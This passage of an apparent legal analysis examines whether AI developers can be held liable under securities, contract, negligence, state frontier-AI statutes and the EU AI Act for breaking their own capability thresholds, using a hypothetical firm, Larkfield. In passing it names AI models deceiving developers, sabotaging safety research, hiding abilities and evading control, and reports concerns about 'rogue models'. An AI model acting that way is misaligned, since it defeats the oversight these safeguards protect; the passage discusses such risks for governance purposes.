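Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. They want to stop the companies from developing AI models, and they cite the executives' warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. A Larkfield customer who paid extra for the promised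 classifiers could probably meet that requirement.

### Securities law

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about safety. The main federal provision, Rule 10b-5, prohibits knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading statement of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. To win a claim, a private investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The rule covers shares in private companies as well as those traded on a stock exchange.

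Courts separate factual claims from vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is puffery because an investor cannot check it, whereas "Every High model we have released has classifiers" is a factual claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's investors over the company's ethics code, which its chief executive had violated. The court considered the code aspirational, not a promise that everyone at the company had complied. By contrast, after an explosion at a Massey Energy mine killed 29 miners in 2010, a federal court let investors sue the company over published accident rates that they alleged were false.

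A safety framework contains both kinds of statement, and a single sentence can combine them. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes on its Transparency Hub how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. An investor could show that "meeting" was false for a particular commitment, but "working towards" would be much harder to disprove.

Threshold findings raise a further difficulty because they are partly opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion in a share offering can mislead investors if the company does not really hold it, if it includes a false statement of fact, or if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need. A developer that wrongly announced "we believe this model is below High" would be safe if it had tested the model properly, but at risk if it didn't disclose that its own testers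 had concluded the opposite.

A forecast gets more protection. Under a 1995 statute, a company is not liable to private investors for a forecast if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The statute does not protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under an older doctrine, specific warnings can still defeat a claim over a forecast made in such an offering. But if the offering documents contain a false statement, buyers of the shares can usually recover from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them.

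These distinctions matter for Anthropic, which filed for an initial public offering in October 2026. In the filing, the company warns that it makes judgement calls about whether models are safe enough to release and that it cannot guarantee adequate safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Such warnings protect a company less if the event they describe has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, because the company had described privacy failures as only a possibility after finding one. Anthropic's November announcement about its automated-research threshold combines statements of present fact about the company's rate of progress with forecasts about future models.

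Suppose Larkfield's shares trade on an exchange and fall from $50 to $40 when the public learns about the attack and the missing classifiers. The promise in the framework concerned future conduct and may have been honest when Larkfield wrote it. Silence about the April release would not support a claim by itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that Rule 10b-5 does not cover pure omissions. Investors would have a much better case if Larkfield had told them in April that it "follows its framework for every release" when its executives knew about the March finding. They would still have to separate the part of the $10 fall caused by the news that Larkfield had misled them from the part caused by the attack itself.

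Few investor lawsuits over broken safety thresholds exist to guide a court. Investors filed 16 class actions related to AI in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornerstone Research counts cited in Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). The recurring themes it lists are exaggerated claims about AI products, hidden costs, infrastructure spending and stock promotion, none of which involves a broken safety threshold.

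### Contract

A contract requires an offer, an acceptance, terms clear enough to enforce, and something of value from each side. Publishing a safety framework seldom meets these conditions. The developer addresses the public at large, asks for nothing in return and usually keeps the right to change the text, so readers have little reason to think that reading it forms a contract. Courts have taken this view of privacy policies. Northwest Airlines gave passengers' data to NASA for a security study, although its website promised not to share such information. A federal court dismissed the passengers' contract claims in 2004, reasoning that a general statement of policy was not a contract and that the passengers did not claim to have read it.

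A framework becomes a contract term when the parties put it in their agreement. A business customer might require Larkfield to "comply with version 2.1 of its safety framework, dated 5 January". A government department could put the same clause in a purchase contract, and a lender or investor could make it a condition of funding. A reference to the framework "as amended from time to time" would give the other party much less protection, because Larkfield could rewrite the threshold without breaching the contract. A contractor that bills the federal government while knowingly hiding a breach of an important term can also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

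Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, someone without a contract can sometimes enforce a promise if they reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, and the blogger Zvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. To use the doctrine, those people would need to show a clear promise and a loss that followed from relying on it. Most would probably fail because they would also have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a policy that the company could amend.

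A Larkfield customer whose contract names version 2.1 has a simple claim for breach, though standard business terms often cap the damages. The hospital has no contract with Larkfield, so it could enforce the customer's contract only if the parties had intended to benefit outsiders such as the hospital, which is unlikely in an ordinary software agreement.

### Negligence

Negligence is the hospital's best claim, because it does not require earlier dealings between the parties. The hospital must show that Larkfield owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

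Courts often look at an industry's customs when they decide what care is reasonable. The leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), involved two tugs towing coal barges north from Virginia without working radio receivers. Other tugs on the route heard storm warnings and took shelter, but these two continued, and two of the barges sank. The tugs' owner could argue that most of the industry had not adopted radios, but Judge Learned Hand held it liable because a suitable receiver was cheap and would have prevented the loss. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

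Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a court can demand more. If other developers put classifiers on models as capable as Larkfield's, Larkfield would look careless for not doing the same. If none of them did, Larkfield could cite this in its defense, but the hospital could answer with *The T.J. Hooper*, provided that effective classifiers were available at a reasonable cost. Arguments from custom are weaker on both sides because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their practice may reflect the choices of one or two.

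Courts disagree about how to treat a company's own policy when it is stricter than custom. Many let the jury consider the policy as evidence but do not treat a violation as proof of negligence. Others are more cautious. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a wet floor, and the trial judge told the jury it could treat the store's safety manual as evidence of what the store regarded as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court rejected that instruction because reasonable care is an objective standard and a company may choose to do more than the law requires.

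*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when frontier developers publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care. This seems persuasive for safeguards that several developers have promised, but less so for a safeguard that only one has promised, because that developer might be more cautious than the law requires. Even then, the policy can show that the developer knew about the danger and thought the safeguard feasible.

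The March finding would be strong evidence for the hospital, because it shows that Larkfield foresaw this kind of attack. The hospital would still face three problems. Courts hesitate to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. Many states also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the hospital's claim would be stronger if the attack had damaged equipment or injured a patient. Finally, the hospital must show that the classifiers would probably have prevented the attack. If the attacker could have used a rival's unprotected model just as easily, Larkfield's breach may have made no difference.

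Larkfield's promise is unlikely to create the missing duty. A company that undertakes to protect others can be liable if it does so carelessly and increases their risk, or if they are harmed because someone relied on the undertaking. The hospital had probably never heard of Larkfield's framework, and the broken promise left the hospital in no more danger than if Larkfield had promised nothing.

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

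A specific promise creates more legal risk for a developer than a vague one, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to delete specific promises. They could replace "We will not release a High model without classifiers" with "we aim to apply appropriate safeguards", and the public would learn less about how the company makes decisions. Executives who speak candidly about danger create a similar risk, as the nonprofits' use of their warnings shows.

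Anthropic's revised policy fits this prediction, and Zvi describes flexibility as its basic design principle. But competition and unreliable tests also give developers reasons to stay flexible. Keeping the original pledge to pause would have been expensive for Anthropic even if nobody could sue over it, so the pledge's removal is weak evidence about the effects of liability.

The objection is much weaker against deception law than against negligence law. A developer can avoid deceiving its customers by announcing a change before it releases the model, without making the new text vaguer. Deception law therefore mostly penalises hidden departures, which outsiders can least protect themselves against. Negligence law would create a worse incentive if courts treated a company's own policy as the legal standard. Larkfield would then owe the hospital more care than a rival that had promised nothing,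 and its lawyers would be right to advise it to promise less. The Indiana court's approach avoids most of this problem. A vague promise also wouldn't let Larkfield avoid a negligence claim, because the hospital could still use the committee's finding and other companies' practices as evidence.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more radical solution, in which developers that accept oversight by private bodies would receive protection from some tort claims. In its full form, the protection would cover harm caused by users who misuse a model, so it would probably defeat the hospital's claim and leave the hospital to bear its $20 million loss or try to recover it from the attacker. Liability under consumer-protection statutes would remain, so Larkfield would still have to tell its customers the truth about the classifiers.

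## State laws that hold developers to their own thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that penalises a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in Illinois the duty to have and follow a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The legislatures left the choice of capability thresholds to developers, who must explain how they set them and then act on what they have published.

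### Who SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and fall under the law.

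The duty to have a framework applies only to a "large" frontier developer, meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few sales could train an equally capable model without publishing any thresholds. It would still have to publish a short report on each new model and would be barred from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk.

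### What a framework must contain

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for identifying models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also explain which safeguards follow from its assessments, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it involves outside testers. Internal use matters because staff may work with the developer's most capable model for months before the public can.

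The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

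Given this definition, the statute's text does not settle whether Larkfield, in the earlier example, could be penalized for releasing a High model without the promised classifiers. If the customer directed the attack on the hospital, the model did not act without human oversight. Larkfield could therefore argue that its promise, though part of its framework, concerned ordinary misuse, which the statute does not cover. The attorney general could reply that the penalty covers any failure to comply with the framework, and that the missing classifiers would also have blocked attacks by an AI agent working unsupervised.

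### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 sets no minimum for thresholds, so a developer could set one so high that no model would reach it for years. The attorney general could seek a penalty against a developer whose framework left out thresholds, because that framework would not comply with the law. But he could not seek one just because he thought a threshold too permissive. If his office announced its own minimum, it would have to take California's procedure for agency rules into account.

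SB 53 also leaves the developer in control of its tests, findings and safeguards. If the developer's framework relies on a committee's overall judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI's does, the developer may comply simply by having the committee make that judgement. A court could still find a violation if the committee never met, or if the committee rated a model High and management ignored the required safeguards. It would be much harder for a court to find a violation if the committee reached a doubtful finding after a real review.

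Developers also have some control over which document the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026. The attorney general might argue that the older documents count as well, because the statute defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the legislature instructed courts to interpret the act liberally. But the act requires a large developer to publish "a" framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to the one they wrote for that purpose. If the developers are right, their most demanding promises may be in documents that SB 53 does not require them to follow.

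### Changing the framework

Under SB 53, a developer must review its framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The legislature set no standard for the justification, so a developer might satisfy the law by saying that a competitor is about to release a similar model. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Even if the law covered the Responsible Scaling Policy, it required Anthropic only to publish the change with a justification.

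The 30 days seem to allow a developer to change its framework quietly, release a model and explain the change later, but doing so would be risky. Suppose Larkfield deletes its promise about classifiers on 1 April, releases the model on 2 April and publishes the new framework on 1 May. Until then, customers would see a promise that Larkfield had already abandoned. However, on or before the day of release, Larkfield must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and the other steps it took to meet its framework. An honest report would probably reveal the change, and a report that implied compliance with the old text could be misleading. The attorney general could also argue that the published version applies until the company replaces it.

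### Misleading statements and enforcement

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. The ban on misleading statements about managing risk applies beyond the compliance document, so it can reach a false claim about a voluntary policy. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

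The good-faith defence for statements does not cover a breach of the framework itself. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its framework requires no extra safeguards may avoid a penalty for saying it complied, but still face one for failing to comply. Its good faith could reduce the amount, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it. Unlike the FTC, the attorney general can seek a penalty for a developer's first misleading statement.

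The attorney general may have trouble finding out about a breach, because no inspector routinely compares a developer's conduct with its framework. Developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and must usually report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Employees who assess or manage these risks can also report a violation of the act, and the law protects them from retaliation.

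Private plaintiffs might be able to sue indirectly in California. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits over violations, while California's does not. California's unfair competition law often lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute, even if that statute gives private parties no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the state's Supreme Court let a private organisation sue under the unfair competition law over a shop chain's alleged sale of cigarettes to minors. A customer who paid Larkfield extra for classifiers could try the same approach to seek a refund or an injunction, but not the $1 million penalty.

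### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards", although it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

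OpenAI had safeguards against malicious users. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and that its classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The Midas Project's allegation concerned safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment.

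OpenAI replied that the group had misread the Preparedness Framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. According to the report, the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the reply that Nolan quotes, OpenAI did not argue that the Preparedness Framework fell outside SB 53.

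The Midas Project reads the clause as requiring safeguards against misalignment once OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity, with no further condition. This is the more natural reading of a requirement attached to the High level. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's reading also gives OpenAI a reason to clarify the framework before a release instead of during it.

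OpenAI's reading adds the condition about autonomy, and the purpose of the safeguards gives that reading some support. A model that can write an attack but soon loses track of a plan is less likely to carry out a long campaign against its own developer. It may still be dangerous inside a company, where many copies can run at once with access to valuable systems. The Midas Project probably has the better argument about the text, since someone reading only the framework would have had little reason to expect the added condition.

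The two sides disagree about the facts as well as the meaning of the clause. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in its two findings. It assumed that the model had reached the High threshold for cyber ability despite having no definitive evidence, but concluded that the model had not reached the autonomy threshold despite having no definitive test. OpenAI could defend this difference if its proxy results for autonomy were clearly low, but a court would want to see those results.

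A court would also have to decide whether the clarification changed the framework. If it only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI did not have to publish anything new. If it added a condition, it was probably a material modification, and OpenAI had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. An explanation in a report on one model would be a weak substitute for this. If the duty to comply depends on the version in force at the release, a later amendment could not cure the breach.

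The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The article still described the February allegation as disputed by OpenAI. Bonta's November suit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack, and no court appears to have ruled on either reading of the clause.

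### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, including the limits of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The laws differ mainly in who checks a developer's compliance and what an agency may add.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must follow its own framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
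| Who checks | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Independent auditor every year, and the attorney general |
| Agency power to set standards | None over thresholds | Power to adopt rules implementing the act | No general power to adopt rules |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

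Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The much stricter earlier text would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version does not include that ban.

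New York and California require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' frameworks as identical, but the difference in wording could matter for thresholds. A statement that a company "considers a range of evidence" might describe its approach, but it is hardly a detailed account of how the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

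Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York's new office may also adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". It can consider extra reporting and publication requirements, and could plausibly specify what a detailed description of a threshold must include. For example, a rule might require developers to name the tests they used and the scores that would concern them. A rule that set the threshold itself would be much harder to defend, because the act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court held that a state health council exceeded its authority when it wrote its own indoor smoking code, balancing health against business interests without direction from the legislature. The office would invite the same objection if it set a national limit on AI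 releases.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this requirement the most significant difference between the three laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, according to DLA Piper (2026), but has not required it.

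Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

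An auditor in the GPT-5.3-Codex case would have had to take a position on the disputed clause, or at least explain why it could not. That would have given the public an outside interpretation of the framework within a year or so, without a lawsuit. But the developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has some reason to accept the client's interpretation. The auditor also has to check only whether the developer complied with its own threshold, not whether that threshold is low enough to protect the public.

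All three states let a federal standard replace some of their requirements. In California and New York, a state agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document violates state law if it then fails to comply, so federal guidance could become enforceable against that developer. Illinois allows a broader substitution, but only if the federal document also requires equivalent independent audits. None of these provisions gives a state agency power to write a capability threshold.

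### Federal challenges

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order aimed to limit their effect through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can pre-empt (override) state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so through a valid rule if Congress has given it the power. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot pre-empt state law without that power. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law as unconstitutional, but the law remains in force unless the court agrees or blocks it while the case continues. Losing broadband money might persuade a legislature to repeal its law, but would not invalidate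 it.

A challenger might argue that these laws force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court considered this a demand for opinions on controversial subjects. Developers could object in the same way to publishing their views on catastrophic risk. California could answer that a framework is closer to a safety disclosure because it describes how a company handles the hazards of its own product. The duty to comply with a framework is less vulnerable to this objection than the duty to publish one because it regulates conduct, but it would apply to little if no company had to publish a framework.

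A challenger could also argue that a single state should not regulate a national industry. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The three AI laws do not favour local companies over outsiders, and Congress can still replace them.

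Congress had passed no comparable law by July 2026. At the Illinois signing that month, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to do so, Capitol News Illinois reported. There is no clear public sign that a federal statute, court ruling or executive action had displaced any of the three laws by December. The White House Accord could not have displaced them because it has no legal force.

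SB 53 has one exception that requires no action by Congress or a court. The act does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. For example, if the Defense Department bought a model under a contract that forbade certain classifiers, but the developer's framework promised them in every version, the developer could follow the contract without violating SB 53. A contract that only allowed the department to ask for fewer safeguards would probably not create a strict conflict.

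### Law or consistency?

Supporters can fairly claim that these statutes turn voluntary thresholds into law. Before 2026, the hospital in the Larkfield example had to prove negligence, and investors had to prove that Larkfield had misled them. Under SB 53, breaching a framework is itself a violation, and the attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the promise or lost money. A large developer also cannot avoid liability by having no framework.

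Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, has described the law as much more modest. He told Nolan that a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it", and that it can change the plan as needed but not violate it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes developers for writing the standards that others use to grade them.

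Johnston is right about the level of protection. If a rival of Larkfield released an equally capable model without classifiers, under a framework that required them only at a much higher level of ability, the two models would be equally dangerous, but only Larkfield would have broken its own framework. A law that adopted Larkfield's threshold would apply to both companies. The California and New York legislatures had considered rules closer to that. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York removed a similar ban from the RAISE Act.

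Enforcing consistency still changes more than Johnston's description suggests. Without these laws, OpenAI can settle a dispute about its framework by announcing what the framework means. Under SB 53, a court can reject that interpretation and penalise the company for releasing the model. The developer can still amend the framework for its next model, but it must publicly justify each material change, and employees, customers and plaintiffs can use a poor justification against it.

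How much this matters will depend on the penalties. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million, and far less for the largest developers. A developer could decide to break its framework and pay the fine if it expected a week's delay to cost more. The statute does not define what counts as a single violation, so the attorney general could try to count each day or each missing safeguard separately. If a court accepted only one violation per release, public findings against the company would probably deter it more than the fine.

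## How European Union law treats developers' thresholds

The European Union also lets developers set their own capability thresholds, but it links those thresholds to a general duty to control risk. A developer that follows a lax framework has mostly met the requirements of California's SB 53, but it could still be fined under the Union's AI Act for leaving a serious risk in place.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

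### From Article 55 to a company's risk tiers

Article 55 of the AI Act covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 requires the developer of such a model to test it by state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 sets no capability level at which a developer must hold a model back.

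Article 56 leaves much of the detail to codes of practice, which developers may choose to sign. The first code appeared in July 2025 and has three chapters. The chapter on Article 55, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

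The framework must divide systemic risks into tiers, which are the code's version of capability thresholds. The signatory must define each tier in measurable terms, at least partly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. A signatory may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four the code specifies: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

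Suppose Larkfield, the company in the earlier example, signs the code and sells its model in Europe. Its High level in cybersecurity would become one of its tiers, and the classifiers would be a safeguard for that tier. Larkfield could go ahead with the model only if it found the remaining risks acceptable, after allowing a margin for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers might defeat. This part of the code has no exception for when a rival has released a model less carefully, though Larkfield could still argue that its own model added little to the danger.

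Larkfield itself would choose the tier's level. But the code requires "appropriate" tiers and a justification of how they keep risk acceptable, so the AI Office could object to a High level that no model would reach for years. The code also requires tiers to be measurable, which may be a problem for developers such as Anthropic, whose thresholds name no passing scores. The code doesn't specify whether an expert panel's judgement counts as a measurement, but it accepts qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical", which suggests that a tier need not be a test score.

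A signatory may change its tiers without permission, but each new version of its framework needs a changelog that explains how and why it changed. At least once a year after releasing a model, the signatory must also review the framework and record any failures to follow it. Larkfield would therefore have to record that it had released a High model without classifiers. The public might never see that record, because signatories publish only a summary of the framework, with sensitive material removed, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

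### What signing changes

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show compliance by adhering to the code, which involves less paperwork and gives them more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission has announced that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. Under the Act, the Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

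A developer that signs the code can still be found in breach of the Act, since the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard, which a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request, would give developers more protection, because under the Act a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Act treats the code as a temporary substitute for such a standard, and none appears to exist yet for models with systemic risk.

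A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could submit its own framework and explain how its thresholds and safeguards satisfy Article 55. It would probably receive more requests for information than a signatory, because the AI Office would have no agreed list of commitments to check. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, sets out the same choice for the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely.

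The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to the code, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The signatories have also formed a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the code consistently.

### What the Commission can enforce

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

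If an attacker used Larkfield's model against a hospital in Belgium, Larkfield would first have to report the incident. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the code allows five days from when the company learns that its model was involved. The Commission could then demand Larkfield's documents, including the safety committee's March finding. If the documents were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and could ask for access to the source code.

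The Commission could also ask Larkfield to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It could demand new safeguards only if an evaluation had raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules or fails to comply with one of these requests. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for developers with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

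The fine would be for breaking Article 55, not for breaking Larkfield's promise. Larkfield could argue that its other safeguards had kept the risk acceptable, and the Commission would have to answer that argument. But the company's own framework would weaken its case, because Larkfield had told the AI Office that a High model needs classifiers. Even if Larkfield had never promised classifiers, the Commission could still argue that Article 55 required them.

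Before imposing a fine under the Act, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Who drafted the code

Article 56 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process". Recital 116, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that the AI Office could consult such groups "where appropriate". Neither text gives the public a right to comment.

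The AI Office opened a consultation at the end of July 2024 and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting that September. The AI Office appointed thirteen unpaid independent experts, mostly specialists in computer science or AI governance, to chair four working groups and write the text.

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, then the final code on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Participants could send written comments between versions. For the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs gave members of the working groups and observers of the plenary 19 days, until 30 March, to respond through a survey. The chairs combined the comments and decided what to change, without needing a consensus. Article 56 did not require them to answer significant objections,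 whereas an American agency must do so in notice and comment.

Developers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. The AI Office held separate workshops for them with the chairs, while most other participants met the chairs in plenary sessions where only a few could speak. This is reasonably defensible, because developers know the technology and only they can sign. But they also gain most from weak commitments, and outsiders can't easily check how much influence developers had. The chairs need the AI Office's agreement to reveal details of the drafting before July 2030.

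On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessments that the code was adequate. The Act is unclear about whether this amounts to approval. Articles 53 and 55 refer to an "approved" code, but Article 56, as adopted in 2024, uses "approve" only for a separate step, in which the Commission adopts an implementing act that gives a code "general validity" throughout the Union. The Commission describes the same two steps in its guidance on a later code about labelling AI-generated content, but for the general-purpose code it has treated the assessment of adequacy as enough.

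The experts drafted a requirement to have tiers, participants commented on it, and the Commission and the Board found it adequate. None of these steps covered any company's actual tiers, and Larkfield then wrote its High level alone.

### Recommendations and guidelines

European courts have ruled several times on the legal force of texts that were never passed as legislation. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a man who had worked in Belgium sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on recommendations in which the Commission had urged member states to recognise such diseases more widely. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no rights he could enforce in court. It also held that national courts must take recommendations into consideration, especially when they help to interpret national measures that implement them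 or when they supplement binding Union law.

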